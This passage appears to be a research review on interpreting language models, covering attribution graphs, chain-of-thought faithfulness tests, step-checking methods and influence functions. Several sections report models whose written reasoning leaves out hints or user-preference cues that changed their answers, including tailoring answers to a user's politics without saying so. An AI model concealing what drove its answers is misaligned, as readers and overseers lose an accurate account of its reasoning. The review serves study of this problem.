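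Fully labelling a graph by hand to read it can still take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5 mini, which described each feature and sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. In the 100 questions about capitals, the model identified the intermediate place 97 times and missed it twice when it was there. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps.

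In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process without a transcoder by using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly. This avoids the errors a transcoder makes in imitating the model, but it doesn't explain attention patterns. Their system found separate groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals. To check the labels, they had an AI model predict from each label how the group would affect possible answers. The predictions had an average correlation with the real effects of 0.81 for AI-written labels and 0.65 for human-written ones.

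A graph can miss important steps even when its labels accurately describe what each group of features does. Automation makes it practical to study many prompts. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another AI model choose ten for people to examine. Two were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

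## Does written reasoning determine the answer?

Attribution graphs take expert work and explain one word of an answer at a time. A model's chain of thought is far easier to read. It can affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier text as input when it generates each new token. But a model can also compute an answer internally and then write steps that don't affect it. The text can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the steps mattered.

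### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that written reasoning must meet to be a faithful explanation. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, because 5² + 12² = 169, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: each step must matter to the answer. If the model still answers 30 after someone replaces a step with its opposite, that step is irrelevant.
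- Causal dependence: the answer must come from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The steps about the triangle look like the reasons for this answer, but it came from the prompt.
- Completeness: the reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
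- Soundness: the steps must follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. A chain of thought that accurately records a mistake in the model's reasoning is still faithful, so it seems clearer to treat the correctness of a step as separate from faithfulness.

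The conditions about causes can fail even when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake and then correct it without saying so. For example, a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, but adds 13 cm to the other two sides to get the perimeter. The written 16 had no effect on the perimeter, and the text doesn't show where the 13 came from.

### Planting a hint

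Completeness is hard to test because nobody has a full list of the causes of an answer. Hint tests get around this by adding a known cause. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and complete reasoning should mention it:

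*acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers*

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The 60 unchanged answers don't count toward the rate.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched their answer after seeing it. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

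This doesn't show that models have become more open since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method of judging. Young's main judge, an AI model, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale phrases and accepted any match. For hints about a professor's opinion, the judge gave a rate of 53.9% and the second procedure 97.3%. Models evidently mention the professor often, but it is less clear how often they present the professor's view as a reason for their answer.

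How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. By the main judge's count, they acknowledged an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time. The low rate for expert opinions is a concern in medicine, because a doctor who tells a model what she suspects is giving it a similar hint.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

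### Cues from tools and documents

Models can easily mention a hint in the user's message, but they increasingly also get information from tools that search mailboxes, databases or the web. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how getting information this way affects what models disclose, using 15 open-weight models including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

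Their cues revealed the user's preference. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text was either a summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

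All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The 11 models that the researchers checked could each identify the preference more than 80% of the time, so difficulty in reading the cues doesn't seem to be the main reason for these differences.

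Asking models to cite their sources helped only some of them. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often answers followed a preference with no mention of this in the reasoning. The gap in this rate between preferences in tool results and those in user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the reasoning more often left out the influence of cues in the user's message.

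An answer can also match a preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this risk by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. Their results suggest that a model's written reasoning may not show which retrieved document it relied on.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so the hint's absence doesn't prove that the written steps are false or irrelevant.

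In a hint test on three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. One of the follow-up tests on these failures replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take this as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of samples would also have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples, and a user normally reads only one.

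Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. They measured each route by adding the hint to only one place:

*direct effect = probability of the hinted answer with (hinted question, original reasoning) − probability with (original question, original reasoning)*

*indirect effect = probability of the hinted answer with (original question, reasoning written after the hint) − probability with (original question, original reasoning)*

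Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint, 40% when only the question contains the hint, and 35% when the hint influenced only the reasoning. The direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, however, reasoning written after a hint in the question's metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

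This reply shows that an answer can depend on reasoning that omits the hint. But if a professor's opinion leads a model to argue for C on chemical grounds, a reader who sees only the chemistry still doesn't know why the model argued for C. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their automatic judge had a precision of only 36% in detecting mentions of the hint. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

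### Swapping a written step

Hint tests look for causes that the reasoning leaves out. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used activation patching to test whether the steps the reasoning includes affect the answer.

The experiment uses 250 puzzles about invented words, each requiring two to six lookups. A puzzle with two lookups might state that Blick's teacher is Grunkum and Grunkum's home is Vassit, then ask for the home of Blick's teacher. The prompt lists all the necessary facts, mixed with irrelevant ones, and tells the model to write each intermediate result as a numbered step.

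For each step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed. Here, Blick's teacher could become Tolpar, whose home is Nemdo. The original prompt also gives Tolpar's home, so the model can look it up in either version. The test then works like this:

1. Run the changed prompt and save the residual stream vectors where the model writes "Tolpar".
2. Run the original prompt to the end of the step where the model writes "Grunkum". At one layer, replace the vectors for that word with the saved ones. The text still reads "Grunkum".
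3. Let the model finish.
4. Count the step as load-bearing only if the answer changes to "Nemdo".

The last condition makes the test strict, because a patch that just disrupts the model might produce some other wrong answer but is unlikely to produce the predicted one.

In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of written steps passed when the researchers patched layer 8 of 36. Patching random positions produced the predicted answer about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. The effect disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the step in earlier layers.

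The researchers also ran the more common test on the same puzzles. They changed "Grunkum" to "Tolpar" in the visible text and let the model continue, and it gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The difference between the tests was largest for two-hop puzzles, at about 20 points, and fell to about 7 for six-hop puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their written steps.

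The patching test may also understate the share of reasoning steps that the answer depends on. When the researchers patched the fact in the prompt itself, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, even though the fact was invented and the model could get it only from the prompt. One likely reason is that a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where the model can still use it. The true share could therefore lie between the two figures.

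The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Its rate fell from 68.4% for two-hop puzzles to 29.7% for six-hop ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model's figures are less certain because it solved only 120 of the 250 puzzles correctly and in the required format.

The facts in these puzzles were only in the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can carry a fact from its prompt through a written step to its answer, but not that the written step matters when the model recalls the fact from training. Asked who the *Imagine* singer's wife was, a model might write "John Lennon" as a step and still produce "Yoko Ono" from a memorised association. Invented words rule out such shortcuts, so answers may well depend less on written steps when the facts are familiar.

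### Planting an error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used ordinary test questions, which allow such shortcuts. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

In one of their examples, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers changed the reasoning step "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12". The model can ignore the error and answer 8, explicitly correct the 7 to 3 and answer 8, or carry the error through and answer 12.

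They tested three models on GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which the error carried through to a wrong answer:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

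Gemma's accuracy without interference was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. Llama showed a similar pattern. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed far fewer errors on the two harder sets.

The comparison between datasets had a flaw, because the researchers had changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two. Gemma might simply have found wrong numbers easier to resist. They therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks:

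| Error carried through (Gemma) | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error carried through more often on the harder task. Across all 28,584 cases, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation explained by Jia and Mu's statistical model, and the kind of error accounts for 0.8%. The 0.8% figure seems to understate the effect of the kind of error, which made a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic. Their best evidence that difficulty matters comes from MMLU, where all subjects had the same question format and kinds of error. Errors carried through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

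The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels, which had marked some correct answers as wrong. The order of the datasets stayed the same, with MMLU at 15% and GSM8K at 0%.

Jia and Mu call reasoning "decorative" when the model gets the right answer despite the planted error, but the test doesn't support that conclusion. In the apple problem, the 3 is still in the question, so the model can reread it and recover. This shows that the model can answer without relying on a bad step, but it may still have used the correct step originally. Some of the planted statements simply declared that a wrong option was correct. If a model follows one of these, that shows text can mislead it, but not that its own earlier steps were guiding it.

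### Why the studies disagree about difficulty

Jia and Mu found that models follow their written steps more closely on harder questions, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found no such increase in one model and a steep fall in the other. The two studies defined difficulty differently. Jia and Mu measured it by how often the model gets such questions right. On their easy questions, the model can often reach the answer another way, such as by redoing a sum or remembering a fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane measured difficulty by the number of hops in a puzzle, but each lookup is equally simple and the facts are always in view. Their puzzles use invented words, so the model can't have memorised the answer to even the easiest one.

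The outcomes counted also differed. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer after a planted error, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only one particular answer, which the model can reach only by completing the remaining lookups correctly from the swapped word. If a weak model gets each lookup right 85% of the time, it completes five in a row only 44% of the time. It would then give the required answer less often on longer puzzles even if it used every written step. This may explain part of the decline in Qwen3-1.7B, because its text-editing score also fell substantially as the puzzles grew longer.

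The results are compatible if a written step matters most when the model has no easy alternative to it. Neither experiment tested this directly. Researchers could test it by training a model on invented facts, varying whether it also learns the final answers, and then swapping its written steps.

### Looking for cheaper signs

These interventions require many runs, and patching also requires access to the model's internals. The obvious simpler ways to check whether reasoning was faithful work poorly.

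In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared the earlier steps that a model's predictions depended on with the steps that the text presents as support. Mismatches were more common when the model was uncertain of its answer, but were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

Another candidate is the similarity between a model's internal activity when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the internal vectors in both cases into features and removed the ones they shared. This often made the direct answer much less likely, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% in relative terms, from roughly 50% to 54%. Some of the features that affected the answer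 stood for concepts that the written reasoning never mentioned.

Reading the text closely doesn't help much either. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used five sets of reasoning texts already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. An AI judge that read the text produced by Qwen3 had an average balanced accuracy of about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that tracked the model's internal states with the Jacobian lens reached 75%, but it still gets about one case in four wrong and depends on labels that are themselves only estimates of faithfulness.

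### How researchers use written reasoning

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning. They used GPT-4o to judge from excerpts how much each paper's claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation.

In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Most of these papers used the reasoning as part of a method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, while 3.1% of all papers relied on it for safety or to justify deployment. A further 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't use it for anything else. The share of papers with a central claim that depended on faithful reasoning was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and about average in law and finance (3 of 13).

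The overall figure may be considerably too high. As one check, Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, and they disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 that it had placed in the top two categories. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 there, so nearly half of those would be in doubt. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that the chains explained the model. The researchers checked the papers in medicine, law and finance more thoroughly, but the numbers there are small.

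An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can check. But the textbook argument would look just as good if the model habitually copied from the wrong cases, and the doctor would have no sign of this until a diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

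## How can a single reasoning step be checked?

A reasoning step can be true or false, and the model may or may not have used it to reach its answer. Suppose a model warns the patient on warfarin against ibuprofen and gives a reason:

| | The model used the step | The model didn't use the step |
|---|---|---|
| True step: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding." | The warning rests on a real risk. | The model recalled a memorised warning and added a correct explanation. |
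| False step: "Ibuprofen stops warfarin from working." | The warning is right for the wrong reason. | The model recalled a memorised warning and added a wrong explanation. |

The advice is right in every case, but a model that relied on the false step might later suggest a higher dose of warfarin, which would make bleeding more likely.

A pharmacist can look up whether a reasoning step is true, but that doesn't show whether the model used it. Changing the written step and rerunning the model tests whether the answer depends on it. This doesn't show that the step is true, because a model can also depend on false statements.

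Researchers don't always distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that is faithful to what the model used. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning as faithful in 72% of the cases where the answer was right, based on a manual check. Reading the text doesn't show what the model used, so this figure is better understood as the share of right answers that came with sound reasoning.

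### Facts that help without proving anything

A step can also help a model without being a reason for its answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions that mostly need no reasoning, such as who was the tenth king of Nepal. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question, with the models either answering immediately or writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning made all three models more likely to give the right answer at least once, and in one case nearly doubled the chance.

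Part of the gain came from the extra computation a model does when it writes more text. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the more formulaic EntityQuestions. With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later analysis, so meaningless text seems to provide much of the gain when the model gets one attempt. Over many attempts, however, the meaningless text never matched real reasoning, whatever its length.

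To test whether the content also mattered, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it had named the wrong king of Nepal without reasoning, but when given a list of the first nine kings, it recalled the tenth, Birendra.

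A list of the first nine kings doesn't logically imply who the tenth was, so it would fail a logic check for relevance, even though it helped the model recall him. Similarly, "Aspirin also interacts with warfarin" might help a model recall the warning about ibuprofen without proving it.

A model can also write down false facts in this way. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in 100 pieces of reasoning per question, and compared how often the final answer was right:

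| | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared reasoning with correct facts to reasoning with false facts on the same question. When accuracy with correct facts was 10 points higher on one question than on another, accuracy with false facts was only about 8.5 points higher. They take this as a sign that false facts do harm. But random variation in measured accuracy could produce the same pattern, and they didn't insert false facts into otherwise identical reasoning, so the evidence for a causal effect is only suggestive. Checking the facts is still useful, because keeping only reasoning whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

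Related facts help most when the model has already stored the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage.

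GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones.

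The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for storage but all four for recall. Two of the four recall questions also reversed the fact, so a model might know where Oasis first played but fail to name Oasis when asked which band first played at that club. Still, the results mean that if an answer disappears when researchers remove the reasoning, the model may have stored the answer and needed the reasoning to recall it, not to work it out.

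### Scoring each step

Developers can check whether steps are correct by training a second model, called a process reward model, on reasoning whose steps people or programs have labelled right or wrong. This model reads a question and the steps so far, and scores each step. Developers can use the scores to choose between solutions or to reward good steps in training.

The method suits mathematics, where a simple program can label a step such as "15 + 7 = 22". But each score is a prediction, and longer solutions leave more room for error. If a scorer scores 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it will score every step of a ten-step solution correctly only about 60% of the time. The score also depends only on the text, so "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" would get the same score whether or not the model had used that fact to reach its answer.

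### Checking steps against a text

Another approach is to translate each step into formal logic. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give the example of a document which states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the model has to decide whether he qualifies in 2023. One of its steps is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The method checks it like this:

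1. A language model translates the step into a formula, *age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18*.
2. A solver, a program that tests whether one formula follows from others, compares it with what the method has already accepted. The formula doesn't follow yet, because the solver has Charlie's year of birth but no rule about ages.
3. The language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the document or common sense. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.
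4. The solver tries again. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows, and later steps can build on it.

A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if the method finds no premise that supports it, or if the language model can't translate it into logic. Feng and colleagues tested reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical research | Tax law |
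|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| All answers that were right | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Answers that were right when the reasoning passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |

For the biomedical questions, passing the check raised the chance of a right answer by only three percentage points. About three quarters of the right answers came with reasoning that failed the check. The most common problem was an unsupported step, but this can mean either that the reasoning had a gap or that the method didn't find the right premise.

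The solver is reliable, but it depends on a language model for the translations and premises. It would accept a step that follows from "the sky is purple" if the language model proposed that premise. Feng and colleagues therefore had another model judge the premises, and it rejected about 16% of the common-sense premises in tax law and 7% in the biomedical questions. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the premises are correct.

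It also doesn't test whether the model used the text that supports a step. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, added such a test. They estimate which of the supplied facts the model relied on when it wrote each step, and then give the step three scores:

- Groundedness: does the supplied text as a whole support the step?
- Validity: do the facts the model relied on support it?
- Utility: does the step help the model reach its answer?

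Suppose the prompt contains a leaflet about ibuprofen and another about aspirin, and the model writes that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. If only the ibuprofen leaflet supports that claim but the model relied on the aspirin leaflet, the step is grounded but not valid.

NSF-CoT outperformed several other methods on three sets of questions with supplied facts. However, it still relies partly on a language model to judge whether facts support a step, and it can't attribute a step to a fact the model learned in training. For such facts, Liu and colleagues mention a test in which researchers make the model unlearn what a step states and see whether its answer changes. Like the edits described earlier, unlearning could damage the model's knowledge of related facts.

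### Looking for errors in the computation

A model's internal computation may also look different when it makes a mistake. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each step written by Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced each graph to numbers such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

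| | True/false logic | Arithmetic | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it ranks a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one (chance is 50%) | 76% | 92% | 70% |
| The same for the best alternative tested | 59% | 76% | 63% |
| Share of correct steps it flags when set to catch 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The classifier beat methods that used the model's output probabilities or internal vectors, but the comparison didn't include process reward models. The classifier's false alarms would make it hard to use. If 100 out of 1,000 school maths steps were wrong, it would catch 95 of them but also flag more than 700 of the 900 correct ones.

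The classifier also transferred poorly to other tasks. After training on arithmetic, it ranked steps in school maths correctly only 57% of the time. After training on school maths, it did slightly worse than chance on logic. A classifier for medicine would therefore probably need its own labelled examples. Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to build a classifier for unfaithful reasoning, and its accuracy also varied by subject. With Qwen3, one version had a balanced accuracy of 83% on one benchmark but only 60% on biology questions.

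Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation for routine checking, but it can help explain an error. When calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and got the right answer, 147.

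### Machine-checked proofs

Reasoning steps in mathematics and software can be checked much more reliably. A model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People can trust a checked proof without reading all of it, even one as long as the proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

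The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover the entry points of 239 test programs. The proofs show that the programs finish without a crash or memory error on inputs under 64 megabytes, assuming a particular model of the processor and operating system.

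People don't need to know how Claude found these proofs to trust them, because the checker rejects any invalid step and an unused step does no harm. People still have to decide whether the theorem covers what they care about. For example, a proof that a drug dose calculator never crashes doesn't show that it calculates the right dose.

### Why medicine and law are different

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but clinical and legal premises depend on things outside the proof. For example, the claim that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding rests on studies of patients, and new studies could change the estimate of that risk.

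The truth of many premises also depends on the date. A patient's record may no longer be accurate, and a legal rule may have changed since the document describing it was written. In the benefits example, a solver can show that Charlie qualifies if the age limit is 21, but not that the limit was still 21 in 2023.

Other premises require judgement, such as whether Charlie still lives with Bob if he spends most of the year at university. A solver can work out what follows from either answer, but someone has to interpret the rule to decide which is right.

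### A clinical example

Suppose a model has the patient's record and a drug leaflet in its prompt, and writes:

1. The patient takes warfarin.
2. Adding ibuprofen nearly doubles her risk of gastrointestinal bleeding.
3. Relief for a sore knee isn't worth that risk, so she should avoid ibuprofen.

| Method | What it could check | What it couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | Whether each step looks correct, if its training covered medicine | Whether the model used the step |
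| VeriCoT | Whether the record supports step 1, the leaflet supports step 2, and step 3 follows from an explicit premise about the risk | Whether the record is current, the leaflet is right and the premise about the risk is reasonable |
| NSF-CoT | The same support, plus an estimate of whether the model relied on the record and leaflet | Whether those sources are right, or which facts came from training |
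| Computational graph | Whether the computation resembles known errors, after training on labelled clinical steps | Whether the record and leaflet are right |
| Changing a step and rerunning the model | Whether the advice depends on that step | Whether the step is true |
| Proof checker | Whether the advice follows from formal versions of the premises | Whether the premises are true |

Suppose the patient stopped taking warfarin two months ago and nobody updated her record. Step 1 is false, but it matches the record, so VeriCoT and NSF-CoT would find support for it. Nothing would lead a process reward model to give it a low score. The computational graph could look normal too, because the model read the record correctly. Changing step 1 might show that the advice depends on it, and the doctor would then know to ask the patient if she still takes warfarin.

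## Which training documents taught the model a fact?

Suppose a model learned during training that patients on warfarin shouldn't take ibuprofen, and we want to know which documents it learned this from. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too long, so researchers use the finished model to estimate each document's effect, most often with influence functions.

### The influence function

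Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026). The method starts from the gradient of a text, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is how fast the loss on that text rises as the weight increases.

In theory, training ends where the average loss is lowest. At that point, the gradients of all *N* training documents add up to zero, because no small change in the weights would lower the average. If we remove one document, the remaining gradients no longer add up to zero, so the weights have to shift until they do.

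The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, *H*, a table of how quickly the average gradient changes as each weight moves. A small shift changes the average gradient by roughly *H* times the shift, and this has to make up for what the removed document contributed:

*H · shift in weights ≈ document gradient ÷ N*

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the Hessian gives the shift itself. Multiplying the shift by the query gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer, gives the change in that loss:

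*influence ≈ query gradient · H⁻¹ · document gradient ÷ N*

For example, a model might have a single weight and 1,000 training documents. If one document's gradient is 6, the Hessian is 4 and the query gradient is 2, removing that document shifts the weight by 6 ÷ (4 × 1,000) = 0.0015. This raises the loss on the answer by 2 × 0.0015 = 0.003, so the document made the answer slightly more likely. If the Hessian were 8, the document would have half the influence, because the loss on the other documents would rise more steeply as the weight moved.

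In a real model, each gradient has millions or billions of entries. A document scores highly if training on it would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the answer, especially if other documents constrain the weights little in that direction.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Neural networks usually break the assumptions behind this formula. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train a model to a minimum, and that the usual ways of making the Hessian invertible change what the formula measures. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is how the finished model would change if developers adjusted it to make the document count less, while keeping the model's predictions and weights close to their current values. This is different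 from how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on the document.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors in a related family of methods, which follow the training run step by step and so don't assume that it reached a minimum. They compared the estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. One large source of error was that existing methods assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers normally use. For Llama 3.2 1B, correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.33 to 0.67 with small training steps, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 with larger ones.

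Cost is the other difficulty. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, and every document has a gradient as large as the model. Three approximations make the calculation feasible:

- EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 32 million in total.
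- TRAK compresses each gradient into a short list, typically of a few thousand numbers, by adding up its entries in random combinations. Comparing two short lists gives roughly the same result as comparing the full gradients. TRAK then estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients.
- TrackStar also compresses gradients, but first scales down the entries for weights whose gradients are usually large. It gives less importance to patterns that many queries share, such as the template of a question, and rescales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with large gradients don't dominate every search.

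Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC on a small part of the training data. In 2024, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and used it to search all 365 million training passages of an 8-billion-parameter model. This was possible because they compressed each passage's gradient, which let them calculate it once, save it and reuse it for every question.

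### Stating a fact or changing the answer

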